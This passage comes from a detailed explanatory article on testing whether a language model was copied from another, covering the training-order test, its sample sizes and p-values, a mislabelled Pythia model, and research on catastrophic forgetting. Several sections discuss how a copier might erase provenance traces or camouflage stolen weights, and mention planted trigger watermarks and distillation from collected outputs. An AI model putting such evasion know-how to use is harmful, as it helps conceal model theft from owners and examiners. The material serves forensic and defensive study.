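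The proof also does not protect against a dishonest owner, who could sort some texts by the likelihoods the suspect model assigns them and present the result as a training log. As with planted data, an honest owner can rule this out by depositing a record before release, in this case a cryptographic hash of the log (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). The owner does not have to disclose the whole log, because a random sample of a shuffled log is still shuffled, and so is any subset chosen without regard to the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that an owner worried about copyright claims or competitors could reveal only the relative order of the Wikipedia articles.

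### How a tiny correlation becomes strong evidence

Kuditipudi and colleagues do not actually redeal the order. For an independent model, the Spearman correlation follows a known distribution, so they convert it directly:

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

At these sample sizes, t behaves almost exactly like a standard normal variable. In the paper's tests of unmodified models, the correlation was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, which would be worthless as evidence in a small sample. The table shows the effect of a large sample, with only positive correlations counted as evidence of copying.

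| Correlation | Sequences | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 3.2 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.005 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.005 | 4,000,000 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

As in dataset inference, if fine-tuning halves the signal, the owner needs four times as many sequences for equally strong evidence. Training records contain billions of texts, so the owner will usually run out of time or money before samples.

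The most extreme p-values are as easy to rebut here as in the image tests. An expert witness can instead shuffle the order a million times and, if no shuffle produces a correlation as strong as the real one, report a p-value of one in a million. This requires no more queries to the suspect model, because the scores stay the same.

The choice of reference model can decide whether the test works at all. In one comparison, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the deduplicated Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on 20 million tokens of its own training data:

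| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Standard Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Standard Pythia, 1.4 billion | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Standard Pythia, 410 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Standard Pythia, 160 million | 0.001 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.008 |

These results are far weaker than the paper's main result for the same model (8 × 10⁻¹³⁵, from fewer tokens), so they are more useful for ranking reference models than for predicting how strong an owner's evidence will be. The best reference was a model of the same size trained on almost the same data in a different order, but few companies will train a large model twice for this purpose. A smaller model trained on the same data in a new order would cost much less and, judging by the 1.4-billion-parameter result, would still help a great deal.

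The reference model must be independent of the owner's training order. If it derives from the owner's model, subtracting its scores cancels the evidence in a real copy and gives an unrelated model a negative correlation. A test that treats correlation in either direction as evidence could then wrongly identify the unrelated model as a copy.

The openings of texts are more useful for this test because the order effect is stronger there. In OLMo 7B, examples from the second pass over the data also gave better evidence than those from the first. The length of the sequences made little difference for a given total number of tokens.

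### Results on fine-tuned and further-trained models

The main experiments covered 41 models that the original developers or other people had made from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They included models fine-tuned on instructions, tuned to give answers people preferred, or made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The paper's abstract reports p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, but its detailed results contain seven exceptions. Four are Pythia models of the smallest size in the main comparison, and three of those had also become much worse at predicting text. The other three are OLMo models, all with p-values below 10⁻⁴.

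For anyone planning a similar test, the paper's appendix is a better source for the sample sizes than the main text. It lists 100,000 sequences for Pythia, one million for OLMo and OLMo 2, and five million for OLMo-1.7. The main text describes the Pythia sample as 100,000 tokens, but at 64 tokens per sequence it comes to 6.4 million.

The table shows some of the results, together with the correlation that each p-value implies under the formula above.

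| Suspect model | Later training | Sequences | p-value | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | None | 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴² | 0.080 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Preference tuning | 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹³² | 0.077 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Instruction tuning on the Tülu mixture | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.034 |
| OLMo 7B | Instruction and preference tuning | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻²³ | 0.010 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 70,000 more steps of pretraining | 40,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.086 |
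| OLMo 7B | 544 billion more tokens | 1,000,000 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | At least 0.006 |
| OLMo-1.7 7B | 2,300 billion more tokens | 4,000,000 | Below 10⁻⁴ | At least 0.002 |

Preference tuning hardly changed the correlation in Pythia 6.9B. Instruction tuning on the Tülu mixture more than halved it, so an owner would need about five and a half times as many sequences to reach the original p-value. The remaining evidence was still overwhelming.

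The last three rows come closest to the case of a copier who uses continued pretraining. In the Pythia experiment, the researchers treated the model at step 70,000 as the original and the model at step 140,000 as the copy. The copy had therefore trained on about 147 billion further tokens, as many as the original had been trained on. Composer 2's later training was about three times as large as the original training. The two OLMo results show that a trace of the order can survive much longer training, but detecting it takes many more sequences. For OLMo-1.7, four million sequences gave a weaker p-value than 40,000 did for Pythia. In all three cases, the later training used the same kind of text as the original training, so none of these experiments shows what a similar amount of training on, say, source code would do.

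Training on the same data in a new order also didn't quickly erase the traces of the old order. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a three-million-parameter model on 50,000 short children's stories for ten passes, reshuffling them before each one. The likelihoods the final model gave the stories generally correlated with their order in each of the last four or five passes, and in some but not all of the earlier ones.

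An examiner should test the order of each pass separately. The deduplicated Pythia models went through their data about one and a half times. In one copy, fine-tuned by the research group CarperAI, testing the order of the first pass gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹²⁹, while testing the second gave 0.58. An examiner who tested only the second pass, assuming that recent data always leaves the clearest trace, would have missed the copy. The second pass was short and came when the learning rate was low, which may explain the difference. After running three tests, an examiner can multiply the smallest p-value by three to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

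Models that had not trained on the order being tested behaved as the theory predicts. The paper's detailed results contain about 120 such comparisons, including tests of Llama 3 and OLMo against the Pythia orders, and the lowest p-value was 0.014. The comparisons overlap, since many involve copies of the same model, but they show no sign that the test produces false alarms more often than it should.

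### Evidence from other experiments

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary post-training weakens traces of training data. The researchers repeated the official mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, which uses 50 billion tokens, but replaced some of the text with documents from 7,814 matched pairs. The released model used the same seed and otherwise identical data, so it showed how the model would have behaved without those documents. The researchers then put both models through the complete official post-training. Afterwards, the average effect of training on a document was 89 per cent of its previous size. If the noise stayed the same, an owner would need about a quarter more texts to compensate.

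That experiment tested whether the model had trained on the texts at all, rather than in what order, and it needed far fewer of them. Whether a model trained on a document makes more difference than whether it saw the document early or late. Banaei and colleagues calculate that, with a close reference model and similar documents for comparison, 13 matched pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting training on a collection at the 5 per cent significance level. Individual documents varied too much to tell reliably whether the model had trained on any one of them.

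Training order also affects a model's internal activations. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on several datasets in turn, each about different entities, and then asked it about those entities. The model's average activations for the datasets lay along a straight line in the order of training. When the researchers trained the model on an early dataset again, that dataset's activations moved to the "most recent" end, and the arrangement persisted through further training on a mixture of data. An owner with access to a suspect's weights might use such activations as additional evidence. But these datasets came in separate blocks, each repeated five times, so their order was much easier to detect than the order of individual texts in a shuffled run. The method also lacks the proof that makes the likelihood test's p-value reliable.

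Distillation seems to remove the evidence. Potts says that in pilot experiments on models trained on the owner's outputs, the team found a signal only when the set of outputs was enormous, possibly as large as the owner's original training data. A developer in Anthropic's position, with no reason to think anyone has taken its weights, would probably learn nothing from this test.

### The mislabelled Pythia model

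The test also exposed an error in a widely used research model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, which should have trained on the deduplicated Pile. Kuditipudi and colleagues found no correlation between the model's likelihoods and the deduplicated order (p = 0.91), but a very clear one with the order of the standard Pile (p = 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰). They concluded that the model had probably trained on the standard data, contrary to its documentation.

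In 2024, Lesci and colleagues had already left the 2.8-billion-parameter version out of their estimates of memorisation in the Pythia models because its checkpoints did not seem to match the recorded data order.

A later blog post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, tried to check the finding with a different method. The blogger started from the model's published initial weights and repeated the beginning of its training, once on the standard Pile and once on the deduplicated one. Different hardware made an exact reproduction impossible, so the blogger measured how far each result was from the published checkpoint. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 for the standard data and 2.63 for the deduplicated data. The standard data came closer in every comparison, whatever the hardware settings. As a control, the blogger did the same with the 70-million-parameter deduplicated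 model, which nobody suspected of being mislabelled. After 1,000 steps, the deduplicated data was closer, with a distance of 113 compared with 122 for the standard data.

The blogger calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". The distances differ by only about a tenth, but the control makes it hard to attribute the result to the method.

The same investigation found that some files in the repository for the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model were copies of the checkpoints labelled as deduplicated, and that others were almost identical to the last of those checkpoints. This fits the training-order results, in which the two supposedly different models have nearly the same p-value against the standard order (5 × 10⁻⁶² and 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰). The files don't show how the error arose, and the test can't either, because it only matches weights to a training order. The developers may have trained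 the deduplicated model on the wrong data or uploaded the standard model under both names.

An examiner who trusted the labels might have chosen pythia-2.8b as the reference model when testing pythia-2.8b-deduped. The two models are near-copies, so subtracting one from the other would have left almost nothing to correlate.

### When the suspect returns only text

If an interface does not report probabilities, the owner can estimate them by sampling. The owner submits the opening of a training sequence, lets the suspect model generate the next token, and records whether it matches the real one. A single attempt gives only a yes or a no, but the test needs the estimates only to rank the texts in roughly the right order overall, not to be accurate for each text.

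Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on OLMo 7B with three million sequences, using the first 16 tokens of each as the prompt:

| Attempts per sequence | Correlation between estimated and actual ranking | p-value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 0.85 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 0.92 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The result for 16 attempts is slightly weaker than that for four, presumably by chance. Going from one attempt to four raised t only modestly, from about 3.6 to 4.9. Using the same 12 million queries on different sequences should have raised it to about 7.2. An owner with a long training record would therefore do better to submit new sequences than to repeat old ones.

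The test costs little money. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that log-likelihoods for 64 million tokens were typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. They estimated that obtaining these would cost 179.20 dollars at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, although they did not test that model. The estimate assumes eight million sequences of eight tokens, with seven requests for each, because an interface that gives probabilities only for the tokens it generates requires a separate request for each position in a sequence.

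The number of requests is a bigger obstacle than the price. Seven requests for each of eight million sequences make 56 million, which would take six and a half days at 100 a second. Many services would limit an account long before that, and an operator who examined the traffic would see millions of text fragments, each sent with a request for a single token. The fragments would also reveal part of the owner's training data. These problems disappear if a court orders access to the weights. A single Nvidia A100 graphics chip can calculate the likelihoods of a million 64-token sequences under a 6.9-billion-parameter model in about 75 minutes.

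### When the owner has only text the suspect has produced

Sometimes the owner cannot query the suspect model, for example when a social media account seems to post a model's output. Kuditipudi and colleagues devised two tests for this situation.

The first looks for short runs of words that the suspect text shares with the training data. A model reuses phrases from its training data, and it reuses those from recent batches slightly more often. The owner indexes the phrases in the training data by batch, counts how many phrases in the suspect text match each batch, and correlates the counts with the order of the batches. The researchers matched runs of up to eight tokens against a sample of the first 100,000 batches of the deduplicated Pythia data.

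The table gives the median p-values for text from the 6.9-billion-parameter model at different points in its training. Step 100,000 represents an unaltered copy, and later steps represent copies trained further.

| Training step | 640,000 tokens of text | 1.28 million | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 110,000 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
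| 120,000 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| 130,000 | Not significant | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| 143,000 | Not significant | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Even for an unaltered copy, the median p-value was still 0.30 at 640,000 tokens and fell below 0.05 only at 1.28 million, or roughly a million words, so the test needs more than the several hundred thousand tokens the paper states. With 19.2 million tokens, the test gave only borderline evidence after 10 per cent more training and none after 43 per cent, so the paper is generous in describing it as able to withstand substantial further training.

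Real conditions would probably be harder still. The researchers prompted the model with openings from the Pile, which encourages it to reuse phrases from its training data. The test became much weaker when the model wrote without a prompt at low temperature, which makes its output more predictable. A single account is unlikely to post enough text for the test, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using it to estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from a given model.

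The second test needs far less text but much more computing. The owner goes back to a checkpoint from near the end of training and repeats the last part several times, each time with the same data in a new random order. The text of a copy should be slightly more likely under the original model than under these reshuffled versions, because only the original shares the copy's training order. The owner calculates

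z = (log-likelihood under the original − average under the reshuffled versions) / standard deviation among the reshuffled versions

Suppose the suspect text has an average log-likelihood per token of −2.410 under the original model. Under the reshuffled versions, the average is −2.420 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The original value is then 3.3 standard deviations above the reshuffled average.

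Most of the evidence for this test comes from models with three million parameters that the researchers trained on 500,000 children's stories. When they repeated only the last 2 per cent of training, 320 tokens of text from an unaltered copy were enough for a p-value below 0.001. But after the copy was fine-tuned on another 5,000 stories, 1 per cent of the original training, the test no longer worked reliably even with 32,000 tokens. The researchers made the test more robust by first fine-tuning the original and reshuffled models on the suspect text, to imitate what the copier may have done. This needed much more text, however, and also failed at the 1 per cent level. Repeating a larger part of the training also made the test more robust.

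The researchers also tried the second test on larger models, using three published versions of OLMo 2 trained on the same final 50 billion tokens in different orders. They generated 640 tokens from one version and compared it with the other two. The median p-value was 0.006 for the model with one billion parameters and 0.001 for the one with seven billion.

Those p-values are much too small, because the researchers converted z as if they knew the standard deviation exactly, when they had estimated it from only two models. They acknowledge that this makes the results volatile, but it also makes them biased. If the log-likelihoods follow a normal distribution, the correct p-values are about 0.15 and 0.12. Without that assumption, a single comparison is even weaker evidence, because an independent text would be most likely under the original model one time in three by chance. The repeated trials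 suggest a real effect, since independent texts would give a median p-value of about 0.5, but no single result of this kind would justify an accusation.

An owner can get a valid p-value from the second test by making more reshuffled versions and applying the same ranking argument as in the main test. With 19 versions, an independent text has a 1 in 20 chance of being most likely under the original, which gives a p-value of 0.05. If each version repeats the last 1 per cent of training, all 19 together take about a fifth of the compute used to train the model. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 versions, which need about as much compute as training a second model.

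## What it costs a copier to hide a model's origin

In 2021, Maini and colleagues argued that a copier who trains a stolen model until the evidence disappears will also damage it. Their conclusion needs three premises:

1. Removing the traces takes large changes to the weights.
2. Large changes to the weights destroy the model's abilities.
3. Restoring those abilities costs about as much as training a model honestly.

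The argument fails if any of these three assumptions is false. Nobody seems to have tested them all together. However, recent work on forgetting measures how weight changes relate to lost abilities, and a few fine-tuned models have lost the traces of their origin by accident.

### Why new training damages old abilities

A neural network uses the same weights for many purposes. A weight that helps a language model write Python may also help it do arithmetic or follow a story in French. During the original training, a step that harms one of these abilities matters little, because later batches train that ability again and correct the weights. A narrow fine-tuning dataset lacks the examples that would correct them, so the damage builds up.

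A standard approximation estimates how much. When the original training ends, the weights are near a point where small movements hardly change the loss on the old data. Beyond that, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, and faster for some weights than for others. Ignoring interactions between weights gives

loss increase ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the original training and θᵢ is its value now. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared rate at which the model's log-probabilities on the old data change as the weight moves. It is large if the old abilities depend heavily on that weight.

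Suppose a network has only two weights, with Fisher information of 100 and 0.01. Moving the first weight by 0.2 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2, which would ruin a language model. Moving the second by 2, ten times as far, raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 2² = 0.02, which few users would notice. A copier could therefore erase the traces of the owner's training examples with little harm to the model if they were in the second weight, but would ruin the model if they were mainly in the first.

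*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies nearly the same formula during fine-tuning, penalising weight changes in directions that harm what the model could already do. With the penalty, the model kept about four percentage points more of its earlier performance than without it. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further, but the model learned the new task less well or more slowly.

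### Weight changes as a guide to damage

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether the size of a weight change predicts how much a network forgets. They trained a small network to recognise pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then continued training on the digits alone, using different methods and settings, and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure of change explained.

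| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Total change in the weights | 34% |
| Change in the weights, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Change in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Change in outputs on the new task (KL divergence) | 96% |

The formula's weighting by Fisher information improved the prediction but left about two-fifths of the variation unexplained, possibly because the formula is accurate only for small movements and ignores interactions between weights. Some networks forgot after their weights moved only a little, while others did not forget even when their weights moved a long way.

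The best predictor, KL divergence, measures how far a model's probabilities have moved from the original's:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to answer y. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives each of them half the time. A fine-tuned model that splits its answers 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.02, while one that splits them 99 to 1 has a divergence of 1.6. Both models are always right, but the one that has almost dropped an answer has probably forgotten more of its earlier training.

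In language models with three billion parameters, KL divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation, so it is only loosely true that large weight changes destroy a model's abilities. A copier may be able to change the weights a lot without much damage if the outputs stay close to the original's. But a copy with nearly the same outputs may also preserve the small differences in likelihood that an owner looks for. The experiments did not measure those differences.

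### How much language models forget

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, including legal documents, emails and code. They changed all the weights and stopped each run when the model did best on unseen text of the new kind. A single formula predicted the loss on the original kind of data with an average error of about 0.5 per cent:

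loss after = loss before + A Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ + E

Here D is the number of tokens in the new dataset, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of original training data mixed into the fine-tuning. The researchers fitted the other five constants separately for each kind of text. With their constants for code from GitHub and a dataset of 30 million tokens, the formula gives these increases in loss:

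| Parameters | No original data | 1% original data |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.12 | 0.06 |

About 0.05 of each figure is the constant E, which reflects raising the learning rate again after the original training had lowered it. The larger model forgot much less, and a small amount of original data removed most of the remaining damage. In one run, 1 per cent came to only about 600,000 tokens.

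A copier who takes a model's weights usually doesn't have its training data, and substitutes may be less effective at preserving the model's abilities. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on medical material mixed with ordinary English web text, which was used in place of Qwen's original data. Even when web text made up half the mixture, the model kept only a little more of its other abilities than it did without the text, and this benefit shrank as medical training increased. The model also learned less of the medical material when web text was included.

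Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights, also tends to reduce forgetting. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (not the Biderman who led the Pythia study) made an early comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics, then averaged its accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would score about 33 per cent.

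| New training data | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Programming instructions | 41.4% | 50.9% |
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics instructions | 55.9% | 56.7% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 61.3% | 61.6% |

The instruction sets had only 73 million and 103 million tokens, which the models went through up to 16 times, yet they did more damage than 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. The amount of further training is therefore a poor guide to how much ability a copy has lost. LoRA's advantage on code came with weaker programming performance. After 20 billion tokens of code, the LoRA model solved 22.4 per cent of a set of programming problems, compared with 26.3 per cent after full fine-tuning.

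Later results conflict on how reliable the advantage is. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, a small older language model, forgot 19.9 per cent of its earlier tasks on average with full fine-tuning and 0.6 per cent with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5 per cent compared with 64.5 per cent with full fine-tuning. In the Brazilian study, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning at both training scales. The learning rate may explain part of the conflict. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually causes less forgetting even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but can cause more at high learning rates.

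Reinforcement learning did the least damage to a model's other abilities in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. With reinforcement learning, the model improved at these tasks while its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce prewritten answers, produced similar scores on the new tasks but lowered scores on the unrelated tests much more, especially after training on mathematics.

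Their explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives fairly often, so the model's outputs change less. In the digit experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internals of a similar Qwen model and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the components the model had used for earlier tasks. The model also learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning, and changes in its outputs did not fully account for the forgetting.

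### How much training it takes to erase a trace

Studies of provenance rarely report how far a copy's weights have moved, so the evidence on the first premise is mostly about how long or by what method the copy was trained. In the original image experiments of Maini and colleagues, the copy was fine-tuned for five passes through a set of 500,000 images. It processed 2.5 million images in total, half as many as in 100 passes over the original training set, and still carried clear evidence of its origin. A Pythia model also kept a strong trace of its training order after as much further pretraining as it had already received.

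The training method seems to matter as well. A developer called Neelectric released two further-trained versions of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, one made with supervised fine-tuning and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested both against OLMo 2's training order:

| Model | p-value | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0075 |
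| After GRPO | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0076 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0051 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed about a third of the correlation, while reinforcement learning left it intact. This comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have trained for different lengths of time. But it suggests that a training method that preserves a model's abilities may also preserve the owner's evidence, as we would expect from the 2021 argument.

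Traces of individual examples can disappear much more easily. After Jagielski and colleagues removed canaries from a speech model's training data, the canaries became almost undetectable as the model continued ordinary training meant to improve it. The first premise is therefore false for a single example. It has better support when a test pools faint traces from many thousands of texts, especially in a large model.

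### The small Pythia models that escaped

The closest thing to a real test of the 2021 argument comes from three fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters. The training-order test gave a p-value of 0.64 for a financial model from LinguaCustodia, 0.33 for a model tuned on the Tülu 2 instruction mixture, and 0.027 for a Lambda Labs model tuned on synthetic instructions.

All three models had also become much worse at predicting their original kind of training text. Their loss was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. A model with a loss of 3 is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options, and a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 raises that number to between 90 and 270. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that a copier in this position can escape detection only by seriously degrading the model.

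Size was probably part of the reason. Lambda Labs used the same synthetic instructions to tune larger Pythia models, and the test detected both of them:

| Parameters | p-value before fine-tuning | p-value after | Correlation remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.027 | About 20% |
| 6.9 billion | 8 × 10⁻¹³⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | About 28% |
| 12 billion | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ | 6 × 10⁻³⁶ | About 47% |

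The last column comes from converting each p-value back into a correlation. The smallest model initially had the weakest trace and lost the largest share of it. The larger models may also have had gentler training settings, so size may not explain the whole difference. A 6.9-billion-parameter model tuned on an earlier version of the Tülu mixture showed a similar pattern, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻²⁷.

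Some of the evidence may also have survived in the small models. If the correlation found in the small Lambda Labs model with 100,000 sequences is accurate, testing a million would give a p-value of around 10⁻⁹. The other two show no detectable correlation, but with this sample size they could still have up to about a fifth of the original correlation. An owner who got such a result should test more sequences before concluding that the evidence has gone.

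The three models also don't show that erasing a trace requires this much damage. Their developers weren't trying to hide the models' origin, and all three names include "pythia". They therefore had no reason to look for a way to remove the traces while preserving general ability. Their fine-tuning also seems to have done much more damage than necessary. The three models' loss increased by 1.5 to 2.6, whereas the formula from Bethune and colleagues gives an increase of 0.12 for a model of nearly the same size fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of code.

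Loss on pretraining text is also a poor measure of a copy's value. A financial model that predicts ordinary web pages badly may still classify company reports well, and a chat model's higher loss may reflect a change in style more than a loss of knowledge. The training-order test uses likelihoods on the same kind of text, so fine-tuning that disturbs those likelihoods can both raise the loss and hide evidence of the model's origin. Measuring what the copier lost would require testing the models on the tasks their users care about.

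### Losing memories without losing ability

The main objection to the 2021 argument is that a copier might be able to remove the traces of single training examples without reducing the model's general ability. In the linear classifier that Maini and colleagues used to explain dataset inference, the difference between the margins on training and new examples comes entirely from the weights that respond to noise. Setting those weights to zero would remove the owner's evidence and make the classifier more accurate.

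Real networks don't separate the two so neatly, but Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a partial separation. They edited the weights of OLMo 2 7B to suppress its recitation of memorised text. On a set of passages from its training data that it could recite almost perfectly, exact recall fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. On famous historical quotations, it fell to 16.1 per cent. Other abilities survived to varying degrees:

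| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |

Some of the losses were very specific. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model produced the same reasoning as before, up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. It also lost rare facts more readily than common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. A copier selling a logic tutor might accept these losses, but one selling a research assistant probably would not.

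The edit raised the loss on general text by about 0.18, roughly an eighth of the smallest increase among the three Pythia models. Merullo and colleagues' explanation fits the two-weight example. They say that each memorised text depends strongly on a few directions in the weights, but that these directions differ between texts. They matter little on average over a large dataset, so changing them does less harm than changing those that many texts share.

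The edit even improved accuracy in an image classifier. The researchers had given a tenth of the training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.5 per cent of those labels, down from 81.6 per cent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. This case is especially favourable because forgetting a label usually helps a classifier only when the label is wrong.

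These results weaken the 2021 argument but don't show that a copier can defeat a test of origin. The experiments measured recitation, while dataset inference and the training-order test rely on much fainter traces of the training data. Ordinary instruction tuning can stop a model from reciting books, and further fine-tuning can bring the recitation back, so the edit may also have hidden some memories without erasing them. Potts suggests that such edits might help camouflage a copy but treats this as an open question. Running the training-order test on the edited OLMo model would test this directly.

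Planted data has the same problem. Researchers have removed some planted marks with little loss of accuracy, and Maini and colleagues listed vulnerability to deliberate attack as a weakness of watermarks.

### What repairing the damage would cost

The third premise has the least direct evidence, because studies of forgetting usually measure how to prevent it rather than how much it costs to reverse. Bethune and colleagues found that their smaller models could lose up to 80 per cent of their pretraining progress. If a copier had to repeat most of that training, the repair might cost nearly as much as building a model honestly. They add that larger models lose a smaller share of their progress, but the same share costs more to replace because the original training was more expensive.

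Preventing a model from deteriorating can take far less computation than rebuilding it afterwards. In the run that needed about 600,000 tokens of original data, the model processed about 59 million tokens in total. That total was at most 1.2 per cent of the tokens in its pretraining, and computation for a given model rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A copier who had suitable data would therefore have little reason to let the model deteriorate and then rebuild it. The same data might also slow the loss of the owner's traces by keeping the weights near their original values. To know whether this method helps with concealment, someone would have to measure both the deterioration and the loss of traces in the same copy.

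A company may want further training anyway, as Cursor did for Composer 2, but the premise also counts all such training as a cost of hiding. If training done for a copier's own product happened to erase the traces, hiding the model's origin would cost nothing extra. For a copier who only wants to resell a model under another name, the whole cost of further training reduces the saving from copying.

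Szyller and colleagues hid a classifier's training images from dataset inference, but this lowered its accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points. Potts argues more broadly that hiding from the training-order test takes so much extra work that the theft becomes pointless. That is a reasonable interpretation of the fine-tuned and further-trained models in the study, but their developers weren't trying to evade the test. A copier who was trying might find an easier way, as Potts acknowledges.

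### Taking the outputs instead of the weights

A distilled model does not contain the original's weights, so the copier has no inherited traces to erase and no damage to repair. For image classifiers, the original's answers can still reveal enough about its training data for dataset inference to work, although the evidence is usually weaker than for a fine-tuned copy. Maini and colleagues noted that copying through queries also took the most resources of any kind of theft they tested, because it needed so many queries. They trained their copies for 20 passes over 500,000 images, which meant processing 10 million images, twice as many as in 100 passes over the 50,000 original images. By that count, the copier avoided collecting and labelling data but did not reduce the amount of training, though the copies were smaller networks and so needed less computation per image.

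A developer can avoid much of the cost of training a language model by starting from an open model and fine-tuning it on another model's answers. The training-order test is unlikely to detect this, since the pilot experiments Potts describes suggest that the test may need about as much output as the owner had training data. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges in total, or about 16 billion tokens if each exchange averaged 1,000. The training datasets in the study by Kuditipudi and colleagues contained between 300 billion and 4 trillion tokens. A distilled model could therefore gain useful abilities from far fewer outputs than the test would need. The owner would have to look for evidence that survives in the answers, such as unusual shared mistakes, or for account records showing who collected the answers.

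## Choosing a test and judging its result

An owner who suspects a copy can run only the tests that its records and its access to the suspect model allow.

| The owner has | Access to the suspect | Test | Main cost | What a positive result can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A log of the shuffled training order | Token probabilities, or text answers with more queries | Training-order test | About 64 million tokens of queries and a good reference model | The suspect derives from that training run, if nobody else used the same order |
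| The log and a late checkpoint | Text the suspect has already produced | Comparison with reshuffled versions | Repeating the end of training at least 19 times | The text comes from a nearly unaltered copy |
| Randomly held-out data | Token probabilities, or labels from an image classifier | Dataset inference | Showing an examiner tens of images, or hundreds to thousands of texts | The suspect retains traces of the owner's training data, by whatever route |
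| Unpublished data | Text answers | Shared mistakes | About 1,000 questions, also put to independent models | Copied weights or distillation, if the data never leaked |
| Planted triggers | Text answers | Counting recalled answers | A few dozen queries, and planting before release | The suspect derives from the marked model |
| Planted ordinary text | Token probabilities | Membership test on the planted text | About 1,000 short texts, a reference model, and planting before release | The suspect derives from the marked model |
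| Only its own model | Weights | Weight comparison | Minutes of computing | The two models share weights |
| Only its own model | Text answers | Output comparison | 500 to 3,000 prompts and suitable control models | Grounds for investigating further |

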